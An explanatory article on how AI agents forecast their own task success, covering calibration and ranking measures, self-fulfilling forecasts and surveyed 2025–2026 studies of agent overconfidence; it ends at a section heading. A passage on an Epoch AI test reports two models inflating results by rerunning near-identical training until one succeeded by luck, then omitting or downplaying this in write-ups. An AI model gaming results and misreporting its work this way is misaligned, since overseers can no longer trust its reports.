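# Self-fulfilling confidence when AI systems forecast their own success

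## What is a self-fulfilling forecast of one's own success?

A self-fulfilling forecast is a prediction that helps bring about the result it predicts. Sociologists and economists have studied such forecasts for about a century, mostly in bank runs, markets and elections. AI agents can make them too. These agents are programs built on a language model that work through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and editing code. Users often want to know beforehand whether an agent will succeed at a task, and the simplest way to find out is to ask it. The agent's answer is a forecast of its own behavior, and making that forecast may change how the agent then does the task.

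Suppose a coding agent reads a bug report and puts its chance of fixing the bug at 30%. It tries one quick patch, runs no further tests, and gives up when the patch does not work. The forecast now looks sound, whether or not it contributed to the failure. Perhaps the agent correctly judged that the bug was hard, and more work would not have helped. Or perhaps the agent could have fixed the bug but failed because the low forecast led it to try only once. In both cases, the record shows a low forecast followed by a failure.

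### Scoring a self-forecast

A self-forecast is an AI system's stated probability that it will succeed at a given task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) call this P(IS), for "probability that I succeed". In their example, a software engineer wants an agent to repair an authentication service. The estimate is 72% before any work starts, 78% during the work and 92% once the patch exists, and an agent told to look for bugs still gives 85%. The patch fails, but this doesn't refute any of the estimates. Even an event with a 92% chance fails to happen about one time in twelve, so testing self-forecasts requires a batch of tasks.

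An agent is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it succeeds, so it should succeed at about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%. It is overconfident when its average forecast is higher than its actual success rate, and the difference is the size of its overconfidence. For example, an agent might rate five tasks at 80% and another five at 40%, then succeed at three from the first group and one from the second. Its success rates are 60% and 20%, so its forecasts are 20 points too high in both groups. Across all ten tasks, its average forecast is 60% and its success rate is 40%, so its overconfidence is also 20 points.

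Discrimination is a separate quality, the ability to rank tasks that will succeed above tasks that will fail. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) gives the standard formula, which counts ties as half. The agent's four successes and six failures form 24 pairs. The success has the higher forecast in 12 pairs, the lower in 2 and the same in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

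The Brier loss responds to both qualities at once. For a single task it is (p − Y)², where p is the forecast and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A forecast of 80% costs 0.04 if the task succeeds and 0.64 if it fails, so lower is better. As long as forecasts cannot affect results, an agent keeps its expected loss lowest by stating its honest probability, a guarantee that lapses once they can. Here are the agent's forecasts beside two alternatives, all scored on the same ten results:

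| Forecasts | Overconfidence | AUROC | Average Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on five tasks, 40% on five | 20 points | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| 60% on five tasks, 20% on five | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 40% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The first and last rows have the same loss for different reasons. The original forecasts are too high but rank the tasks fairly well, while a flat 40% is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling one task from another. Subtracting 20 points from every original forecast improves the forecasts, provided that the same four tasks still succeed. But if the agent works less on a task after rating it at 20% instead of 40%, the results will change too, and the corrected forecasts may again be too high.

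### The response function

Let f(p) stand for the actual chance of success when the forecast is p. This is the response function, and its simplest useful version is a straight line:

f(p) = p* + α(p − p*)

Here p* is the accurate forecast, since an agent that forecasts p* has a chance of success of exactly p*. The strength of influence, α, is the slope of the line, or how many points the chance of success moves when the forecast moves by one point. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) uses the same line, written αp̂ + (1 − α)p, for an expert whose prediction p̂ moves the probability of an event away from its original value p. Chan keeps α between 0 and 1, but negative values are also plausible for an agent's forecasts about itself.

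In the bug example, suppose that p* is 60% and α is 0.5. The agent's forecast of 30% is 30 points below p*, which lowers its chance of success by 15 points, to 45%. In a hundred such runs, about 55 would fail, compared with 40 if the agent had forecast 60%. The low forecast therefore causes about 15 of the 55 failures, though nobody could tell which ones by looking at individual runs. If α were zero, about 40 runs would fail whatever the agent forecast.

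An agent might do better or worse than p* if it made no forecast, so p* is not necessarily its true ability. The straight line is also a simplification. An agent might give up when it forecasts 10%, work hard at 60% and grow careless at 95%, which would make α positive over one range of forecasts and negative over another.

### Being right and making it so

A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning it is accurate even after allowing for its own influence. (The essay *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* applies the same condition to an AI oracle, a system that makes predictions, with f describing how the system's beliefs depend on what it predicts.) A forecast is self-fulfilling if it moves the outcome towards itself, meaning α is above zero. Neither property implies the other, but people easily confuse them because the famous examples have both.

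If α is zero and p* is 30%, an agent that always forecasts 30% is accurate, but its forecasts don't affect its success. Had it forecast 80%, it would still have succeeded at 30% of its tasks. In the earlier example, where α was 0.5 and p* was 60%, the forecast of 30% lowered the chance of success by 15 points but was still 15 points too low. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, identifies self-fulfilment by asking whether a different belief would have changed the outcome. If a teacher had held a different belief about a student, the student's results would have changed if the original belief helped to create them, but not if it merely reflected the student's talent. Even a long record of accurate forecasts cannot show whether different forecasts would have changed the results.

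In one recent experiment, an agent's stated confidence seems to have had little or no influence on its success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training that rewarded a small agent for well-calibrated confidence. The agent's average stated confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, depending on the reward. Its success rate on whole tasks hardly changed, from 0.201 before training to between 0.189 and 0.203 after. If low confidence by itself made this agent fail, such a large drop should have noticeably lowered its success rate. But training can change several things about an agent at once, so an improvement elsewhere could have hidden the harm from lower confidence.

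Other experiments are designed to prevent this influence. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for a forecast in one prompt and set them the task in a separate one. *Agentic Self-Awareness* uses a read-only probe whose number never reaches the agent that does the work. Keeping the forecast separate from the task is the right way to measure how accurate forecasts are, but it also means these experiments cannot show what effect a stated forecast has. They also don't rule out an unstated estimate inside the model that affects how hard it works.

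### Forecasts that defeat themselves

When α is below zero, the forecast makes the predicted outcome less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two contrasting hospital examples. In the first, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. In the second, a model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, staff arrange preventive care, and the patient is not readmitted.

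For an agent, the most likely kind of self-defeating forecast is a high one. If p* is 60% and α is −0.5, an agent that forecasts 90% succeeds only 45% of the time, because it skips the checks that would have caught its mistakes. There is some evidence that confidence leads models to skip such steps. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) inserted one sentence of confidence or doubt into a model's reasoning just before it chose between answering alone and calling a tool. The models called the tool less often after the confident sentence, by a median of 20.6 percentage points across nine open-weight models and two tasks. The experiment never ran the tool, so it did not measure the effect on success, and skipping the tool does no harm when the model can solve the problem alone.

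In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put a long stretch of Shakespeare in front of a maths problem. Models reasoned more briefly, mostly because they skipped the checks that normally follow a first answer, and they also stated higher confidence. The irrelevant text may well have caused both changes, so the result only hints at a trade-off between confidence and checking.

### How a forecast reaches the outcome

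For a number to change a result, something has to carry the effect. An agent's forecast has at least six routes:

- An agent that expects to fail may decline the task, and a task that nobody attempts cannot succeed.
- Partway through, a falling estimate may lead the agent to stop when a few more steps would have finished the job.
- The agent may put less effort into a task that it rates as hopeless, or into one that it rates as easy.
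- A language model continues the text in front of it, so a written "30%" becomes part of the input to all the work that follows.
- A user who reads the forecast may act on it, by cancelling the job, say, or by stepping in to help.
- Developers may train later models on transcripts in which low forecasts come before half-hearted work, and those models may learn the pattern.

Barkan and colleagues directly observed how models choose tasks by offering them coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The models accepted or declined roughly in line with their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. On later training, *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) makes the general claim in its title, and its tests include whether a model tries again or stops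 after being told that its answer was wrong.

A forecast can affect success in several ways at once, and these may work in opposite directions. A forecast of 30% may reduce the agent's effort but also prompt a worried engineer to help. So α is a property of the agent, task and users together, and hiding the forecast from the engineer would change α even if the agent stayed the same.

### From bank runs to agents

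The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He describes a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money, which ruins the bank. Merton contrasts this with Halley's comet, whose orbit is unaffected by astronomers' predictions. In his definition, the prophecy starts out as "a false definition of the situation" and provokes behaviour that makes it true. Later writers have loosened the requirement of falsehood. The response function does not require it either, since α can be above zero whether the forecast began too low, too high or exactly right. In a footnote, Merton also mentions the "suicidal prophecy", which prevents itself from coming true.

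Economists worried instead about whether a published forecast can ever be correct if it changes what people do. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that it could not, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), writing about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, replied. They separated public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because nobody hears them, and showed that an accurate public prediction exists whenever the outcome stays within bounds and responds to the prediction without jumps.

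A graph can illustrate the argument. The horizontal axis shows the forecast and the vertical axis shows the resulting outcome, both from 0 to 1, and the two are equal along the diagonal. The response curve starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If the curve is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is accurate.

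The condition about jumps matters for agents because they often act on thresholds. Suppose an agent runs its tests only when its forecast is below 70%, and succeeds 80% of the time with tests and 50% without. Every forecast below 70% then leads to a success rate of 80%, and every forecast of 70% or more leads to 50%, so no forecast is accurate. Even when an accurate forecast exists, the forecaster still has to find it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) notes that Grunberg and Modigliani considered whether such a prediction exists, not how to compute it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, adds that their forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far the public will believe the forecast. Whether repeated forecasts and results come to agree on their own is a separate question.

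In the bank and the election, one party forecasts and others respond. Merton also gives one example in which a person responds to their own forecast. A student who is convinced of failing an exam worries instead of studying, and fails. Biggs counts the placebo effect as another self-fulfilling prophecy within one person, though there the belief usually comes from a doctor. An agent that forecasts its own success is like the student, because it responds to its own forecast. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* breaks the process into steps, in which someone has to find the prediction credible and then act on it, and allows that the predictor and the user may be the same. When they are, a forecast can fulfill itself even if no one else hears it, so the private prediction that Grunberg and Modigliani treated as harmless no longer is.

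A forecaster who also acts can confuse predicting with deciding. "I will finish this today" is partly an estimate and partly a resolution, and an agent that picks a number for its effect on its own work is no longer reporting what it expects. The agent may also judge its own results. If it decides whether the bug is gone, a confident forecast can lead it to judge the same code more generously, which is a good reason to take Y from tests that the agent does not control.

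Because the same model makes the forecast and does the work, it is hard to tell from ordinary evidence whether the forecast affected the result. A gap in the model's knowledge can both lower its forecast and spoil its work, so the two will be correlated even when α is zero. Researchers can test for an effect by starting the same agent on the same bug many times, writing a forecast of 30% into half of the transcripts and 70% into the rest, and comparing how often the agent fixes the bug. They couldn't do this with Merton's bank, because it could fail only once.

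## How accurately do AI agents forecast their own success?

AI agents usually overestimate their chances of success. In studies from December 2025 to November 2026, nearly every model forecast a higher success rate than it achieved, sometimes by about ten percentage points and once by 77. Agents are better at ranking tasks by their chance of success than at estimating that chance, though how much better depends heavily on the tasks. So if forecasts do influence an agent's work, the forecasts involved are mostly too high.

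### Before the work begins

In December 2025, Barkan and colleagues tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 1,140 short Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They collected forecasts and solutions with separate prompts. The forecasting prompt warned that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very costly mistake, but every model still predicted more successes than it achieved.

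The researchers switched off the hidden reasoning that some models produce before they answer, because a model could have solved the whole problem there and reported a result instead of a forecast. This may make these models look worse at forecasting than they are when they can reason first.

Most models ranked the problems better than chance. Barkan and colleagues ordered the models in each family by their scores on general benchmarks to test whether more capable models forecast their own success better. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell consistently as capability rose, and discrimination also appeared to improve. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. However, most of the Claude models discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models.

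Newer results cover longer tasks. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, gave three models command-line tasks such as configuring a server or repairing a code repository. Each model forecast its success on a task five times, seeing only the task description, and the researchers averaged the forecasts. They compared this average with the model's success rate over as many as 32 attempts, which measures its chance of success much better than a single attempt would.

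| Model (October 2026) | Overconfidence on 100 easier tasks | Overconfidence on 89 harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (744 billion parameters) | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B (9 billion) | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B (9 billion) | 38 points | 41 points |

All three models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell. On one of those tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, made a forecast that would have been about right for a much stronger one, as if it had based the forecast on the task alone. Its forecast was closer to its own results on another task, where it forecast 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded 29 times.

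A model can rank tasks by its chance of success fairly well without any information specific to itself. In the BigCodeBench data, all of the original models solved 271 problems and all of them failed another 193. Information about which problems are generally hard for language models would be enough to tell these two groups apart. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found something similar when models predicted their own behavior on tests of capability, sycophancy and other tendencies. Frontier models were not detectably better at this than small ones, and the frontier models' predictions fitted the small models' behavior about as well as their own.

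A model's stated confidence reflects more than a question's general difficulty, at least after the model has answered. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers only between questions that were equally hard for three other models. The results imply that stated confidence still tended to rank right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.74. This extra information may come from attempting the question, in which case the model would not have it beforehand.

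### While the work is under way

An agent's forecasts should improve as it reads the code and runs commands, because it learns more about the task. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In each task, the agent must fix a real reported bug by editing a project's code until it passes the project's tests. Five OpenAI and five Claude models could each make up to 70 tool calls per task, with each call running one command or script. The models had to estimate their chance of success after every call and once more after submitting.

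For most models, the extra knowledge did not help much. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. Discrimination was significantly better after submission than after the first call for just four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned on. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others, which surprised the researchers.

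The Sonnet models' discrimination rose and then fell. They quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which set those tasks apart from the rest. But their confidence also rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail, and by the later steps they ranked tasks worse than at the beginning. Several of the models' rankings improved again when they reviewed the submitted answer.

In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues found confidence moving the other way. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection whose solutions average 107 changed lines across about four files. The model doing the work never made the forecasts. A separate instance of the same model did, with permission to read the files but not to change them. The table shows the average forecast at each stage:

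| Model | Actual success | Before | 25% through | 50% through | 75% through | After | After, told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Kaddour and colleagues call the decline in confidence during the work "cold feet". It brought average confidence closer to the actual success rates, and below the actual rate for Claude, but it did almost nothing to distinguish the runs that would fail. Average confidence in successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence fell more on runs that succeeded (46 points) than on runs that failed (38 points).

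Claude models grew more confident during the work in one study and less confident in the other. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the forecasters and the questions were different. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, which could see its earlier forecasts and had been told that 70 calls were more than it needed. Kaddour and colleagues asked a newcomer to read part of a run and consider, among other things, whether there were signs of confusion, and a reader given that instruction is likely to find some.

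The timing of the forecasts also differed. When an agent in the first study submitted early, the researchers carried its last forecast forward to the remaining steps, so the later averages increasingly describe finished work. In the second study, every checkpoint during the run came before the work was complete. This probably explains much of the gap between the results, since Claude's average forecast rose from 17% at the last checkpoint to 61% once there was a finished patch to read. Both studies found that forecasts on finished work were too high. But the models and tasks differed too, and no experiment has varied timing, model and task one at a time.

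A third study suggests that who makes the forecast does not fully explain how confidence changes during a task. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang et al., November 2026) tested eight recent models on 100 simulated household tasks, such as closing a door and then sitting down. The models were GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra and Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo 2.6 Pro. Each acting agent predicted which of the task's requirements it would meet and stated how confident it was. All eight expected nearly complete success at first and gradually lowered their expectations, but still overestimated their success at the end. These agents were judging their own work, as were the Sonnet models discussed earlier, but they became less optimistic.

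From one report to the next, agents kept the same prediction 87.5% of the time, usually that everything would succeed. When they did revise, their accuracy generally improved a lot, but mistakes about the latest step could mislead them. In one run, the simulator made an agent drop a piece of bread. The agent noticed its empty hand, concluded that it had eaten the bread, and reported progress with 88% confidence while the bread lay in view on the floor. When agents wrongly reported progress and revised their predictions at the same time, the share of the task they expected to complete rose by 31 points on average, and the accuracy of their predictions fell by 27.

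### After the work is done

A finished piece of work should be the easiest thing to assess. For Kaddour and colleagues' three models it was no easier than predicting the result in advance, and possibly harder. These are the AUROCs, with 95% intervals where the paper gives them:

| Model (February 2026) | Before | After | After, told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
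| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

All three models did slightly better before seeing the patch, but with only 100 tasks the intervals are too wide to rule out chance. Most of the intervals include 0.5, so some of these forecasts may have ranked the tasks no better than chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the forecaster put the chance of success at 45% before seeing the patch, because the fix depended on a setting whose exact name it couldn't look up. It gave 82% after reading a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

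The forecasts were also less accurate than always forecasting the model's average success rate. GPT-5.2-Codex solves 35% of these tasks, so forecasting 35% every time would give an average Brier loss of about 0.23. The model's own forecasts after the work had a loss of 0.40. The corresponding losses are 0.17 and 0.65 for Gemini, and 0.20 and 0.36 for Claude. Even the forecasts made after a search for bugs had a higher loss than the constant forecast for all three models.

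Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before estimating whether a patch was correct reduced overconfidence. Average forecasts were 12 to 15 points lower than with the ordinary prompt, which only requested the estimate. On one task, the ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of being correct to a patch that added a missing field to a list. The bug-hunting reviewer correctly noticed that a later function would drop the field, and gave the patch 25%.

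GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell by 11 points on patches that worked and by 12 on patches that did not, so its lower average reflects a general drop in forecasts rather than better detection of bad patches. Platt scaling, a simple recalibration method that fits a curve from stated probabilities to actual results, cut GPT's calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt. Calibration error here is the average gap between forecast and success rate across bands of forecasts. But since GPT's forecasts barely separated good patches from bad ones, the recalibrated forecasts would mostly be near 35%, whatever the patch.

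The other two models seem to have found some bugs when they searched for them. Gemini's forecasts fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Neither difference is statistically significant on its own.

Other researchers have found much better discrimination when agents state their confidence after finishing the work. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.5-397B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence at the end of their runs. On SWE-bench Verified, where the models wrote each patch in a single call, AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.83. It ranged from 0.58 to 0.83 on AppWorld, where agents do everyday tasks in simulated apps, and from 0.85 to 0.94 on simulated science experiments. For Yang and colleagues' household agents, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.86.

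These gaps probably reflect the tasks more than the models. Some failures are obvious from the record of the run, but a failed AppWorld run can look successful, for instance when every command returns a success code even though the groceries are booked for the wrong day. Benchmarks also differ in how much their tasks vary in difficulty. The household tasks range from single gestures to sequences of chores, so a model can rank many of them by length alone, while SWE-bench Pro tasks are uniformly demanding. A model's AUROC on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of its AUROC on another.

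*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found overconfidence with all three methods it tested, and suggests that an agent committed to an action tends to justify it. That can't fully explain why agents overrate finished work, because Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers also overrated it without having committed to any action. Zhang and colleagues also had a second, independent call to the same model reread each run. It distinguished successful runs from failed ones better than the acting agent did in eight of twelve comparisons and worse in three, mostly by small margins.

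Models also don't simply favor their own family's work. In a small test on 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches above Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively, possibly because GPT's patches were better.

### Newer models

Agents built on newer models still overrate their work, with one exception. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had agents rebuild programs from their compiled versions and then score their own work from 0 to 100. The researchers compared each score with the result of hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated themselves about 20 points too high on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently rated itself too high, and gave scores in the mid-90s to some runs that scored below 50 on the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points.

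Opus 5 may seem more modest than older models only because it does better work. Its average test score in these experiments was about 97, which left almost no room to guess too high. It guessed 86 for two runs that scored 99.5 and 96.7, not far from the 80 or so that older models often guessed for much worse work. But on one large program it guessed about 70 and scored 7, and GPT-5.6 Sol guessed about the same and scored 14.5. An agent that always guesses 85 will be overconfident while its scores are low and underconfident once they are high, even if it gets no better at judging its own work.

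The same arithmetic applies to comparisons across model generations. A model that succeeds 22% of the time can overestimate its success rate by at most 78 points, and Gemini 3 Pro came within a point of that limit before starting work. GLM-5.2 succeeded about 73% of the time on the easier terminal tasks, so it could not have overestimated by more than about 27 points. Overconfidence may therefore fall only because models have become better at the tasks, so discrimination is a better measure of self-knowledge.

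The evidence on whether self-knowledge improves with capability is mixed. Among the models Yang and colleagues tested, GPT-6.1 Terra was better calibrated than GPT-6.1 Sol, and Claude Haiku 5.5 was better calibrated than Claude Sonnet 5.5, although Sol and Sonnet are nominally stronger. Results on ordinary questions are somewhat more encouraging. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found that larger models and more reasoning generally improved calibration, and two models beat the human tester. But newer models were not always better, and several did worse than a well-calibrated guesser despite reasonable accuracy.

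A record of past results reliably helps. Yang and colleagues fitted a simple correction curve to each model's confidence, and calibration error fell for all eight models. For forecasts made before the work, it fell from 14–55% to 7–13%. Zhang and colleagues showed each model how it had done on similar tasks where its confidence had been similar. On AppWorld, this raised average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.86. A record that the model graded itself was worse than one with no grades, so the grades had to come from outside. Both methods leave the model unchanged, whereas *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* trained the agent itself on the eventual outcomes.

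An AI agent can overstate its success even when its own reasoning contains the reason to doubt it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new training method. Sol achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human method, and Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both improved their apparent results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one came out well by luck. Their transcripts show that they recognized that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. These reports don't measure calibration, because they covered completed work and gave no probabilities.

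### Could the forecast have changed the result?

Most of these studies measure only accuracy, because the forecast could not affect the work. Either a separate instance made the forecast, or the agent made it after the work was over. In two experiments, the agent made forecasts while it worked, so they may have influenced the results that the researchers compared them with.

| Study | Who made the forecast | When | Could it affect the work? |
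|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues, Python problems | Same model, separate prompt | Before | No |
| Barkan and colleagues, bug reports | Acting agent | After every tool call and after submission | Yes, until submission |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Separate instance | Before, during and after | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Acting agent | At the end | No |
| Suvarna and colleagues | Same model, separate prompt | Before | No |
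| Yang and colleagues | Acting agent | Before, every round and at the end | Yes, until the end |

Yang and colleagues' software showed each agent its past forecasts and actions in every round, so an agent that had written "99%" three times read those figures before choosing its next move. Barkan and colleagues told the agent to try its best, but also that they would judge it on the accuracy of its forecasts and not on its success. An agent that took this literally could get a perfect score by forecasting 0% and not fixing the bug. Nothing suggests that any did this, since all ten models remained overconfident.

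Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had the same problem when they asked agents to forecast how long a task would take. In early runs, the agent had to give its estimate in minutes in the first line of its output. They later asked for the estimate in a separate session, because asking during the task could change how long the agent worked. They switched to newer models at the same time, so we can't tell from their results whether asking during the task had that effect.

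If a forecast does influence the work, the measured overconfidence is no longer simply the agent's error. With the straight-line response function, the gap between the forecast and the success rate is

p − f(p) = (1 − α)(p − p*)

Suppose an agent forecasts an 80% chance of success while it works and succeeds 60% of the time, so it appears overconfident by 20 points. If α is zero, the accurate forecast was 60%. If α is 0.5, the accurate forecast was only 40%, and the agent's optimism raised its success rate by 20 points, which hid half of its error. If α is −0.5, the accurate forecast was about 67%, and optimism lowered the success rate by about 7 points. All three agents would produce the same record. Distinguishing them would require runs with a different forecast or none, and neither Barkan and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report any.

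## Does an agent's confidence decide what it attempts and when it stops?

Confidence affects whether a language model answers a question or declines to. In one experiment, raising a model's internal confidence made it answer nearly every question, and lowering that confidence made it decline two-thirds of them. The evidence on agents is weaker. Agents accept or decline work mostly in line with their own forecasts, and developers can save compute by stopping runs that look likely to fail. But neither result shows that a different forecast would have led the same agent to start or finish different tasks.

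### Answering or declining a question

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested four models on factual questions with four possible answers. In the first phase, the models had to choose one. The researchers measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave its chosen answer, adjusted to match actual accuracy using 1,000 separate questions. The models could not yet decline to answer, so that option could not have affected the measurement. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly.

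The second phase added a fifth option, to decline. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe, although every question did have one. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it would decline. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or decline. This implicit threshold was soft, since ten more points of confidence lowered the chance of declining by only about 12 points.

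Hard questions might both lower a model's confidence and make it decline to answer, even if confidence has no effect on declining. To check this, the researchers ran GPT-4o on each question 20 times with the options in different orders, and used its average accuracy as a measure of difficulty. Confidence predicted declining about ten times as strongly as difficulty did. Difficulty is therefore an unlikely explanation, but testing whether confidence causes declining requires changing the confidence itself.

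The third phase did this in Gemma 3 27B with activation steering. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through dozens of layers. Steering changes those numbers while the model runs. The researchers picked 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to declining, and 25 on which that preference was weak. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups differed in confidence but not accuracy. Subtracting the weak group's average activations from the strong group's gave a direction from low to high confidence. Adding a small multiple of this direction while Gemma reads a new question should raise its confidence, and subtracting it should lower it.

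Without steering, Gemma declined to answer 28.2% of 500 new questions. The strongest steering towards high confidence cut this to 7.0%, and the strongest steering towards low confidence raised it to 66.5%. In a statistical analysis, changes in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect, and changes in how readily Gemma declined at a given confidence level accounted for another 26%.

The 67% is less informative than it looks because the researchers calculated Gemma's post-steering confidence from the same probabilities that determine its choice. Gemma picks whichever of the five options has the highest probability, so a large enough shift in probability from declining to answering is itself a decision to answer. The researchers also derived the steering direction by comparing answering with declining, so it may partly represent a preference for answering as well as a belief about being right.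 The experiment still shows that changing this internal state changes what the model attempts.

In the last phase, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. Higher thresholds made GPT-4o decline more questions, and the answers it still gave were more accurate. But it was much more cautious than the instructions required. In the fitted results, the threshold T at which it was as likely to answer as to decline was

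T = 1.8C − 97.6

where C is its confidence in percent. For C = 80, T is about 46. So when GPT-4o was 80% confident and had instructions to answer above 46%, it still declined half the time. Gemma had the opposite problem. With the original wording it declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 rewordings, and with 13 of them Gemma declined more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. How confidence turns into a choice therefore depends a great deal on the model and the prompt.

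These results mostly concern a model's internal probability, but a self-forecast is a stated probability. Kumaran and colleagues also showed each model its first-phase answer in a separate prompt and asked it to rate the answer from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In all four models, the stated rating helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after controlling for the internal probability. However, the rating separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the internal probability did. The study did not manipulate the stated ratings, so this evidence is only correlational.

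The causal result comes from a single model, and all four models are now old. They also had to answer immediately, without reasoning first. An agent on a long task can reconsider its chances many times, and Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether confidence works the same way in that case.

### More successes at a lower success rate

With higher confidence, Gemma gave many more correct answers, although a smaller share of its answers were correct. The table compares the strongest steering in each direction:

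| | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 33.5% | 93% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Correct answers, as a share of all questions | 20% | 50% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 14% | 43% |

Multiplying the first row by the second gives the third. Per 100 questions, high confidence added about 60 answers, of which about 30 were correct. This lowered the average success rate but raised the total number of correct answers.

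So whether confidence is self-fulfilling depends on how we count declined questions. If declining counts as failing, higher confidence raised success from 20% to 50%, and α is positive. Among answered questions alone, it lowered success from 59% to 54%, and α is slightly negative. This drop probably reflects a change in which questions Gemma answered, so it is not good evidence that confidence made its answer to any particular question worse.

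The extra attempts may not have been worth making. If a correct answer earned a dollar and a wrong one lost a dollar, Gemma would make about $6 per 100 questions at low confidence and about $7 at high confidence, because the 30 extra correct answers came with 29 extra errors.

An attempt is worth making if its chance of success is above L/(1 + L), where L is the loss from a failure divided by the gain from a success. GPT-4o's threshold of 77% would make sense if an error cost about 3.3 times as much as a correct answer earned. At equal stakes, GPT-4o was much too cautious. It would have made $17 per 100 questions when it could decline, compared with $27 when it had to answer everything.

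### Choosing paid work

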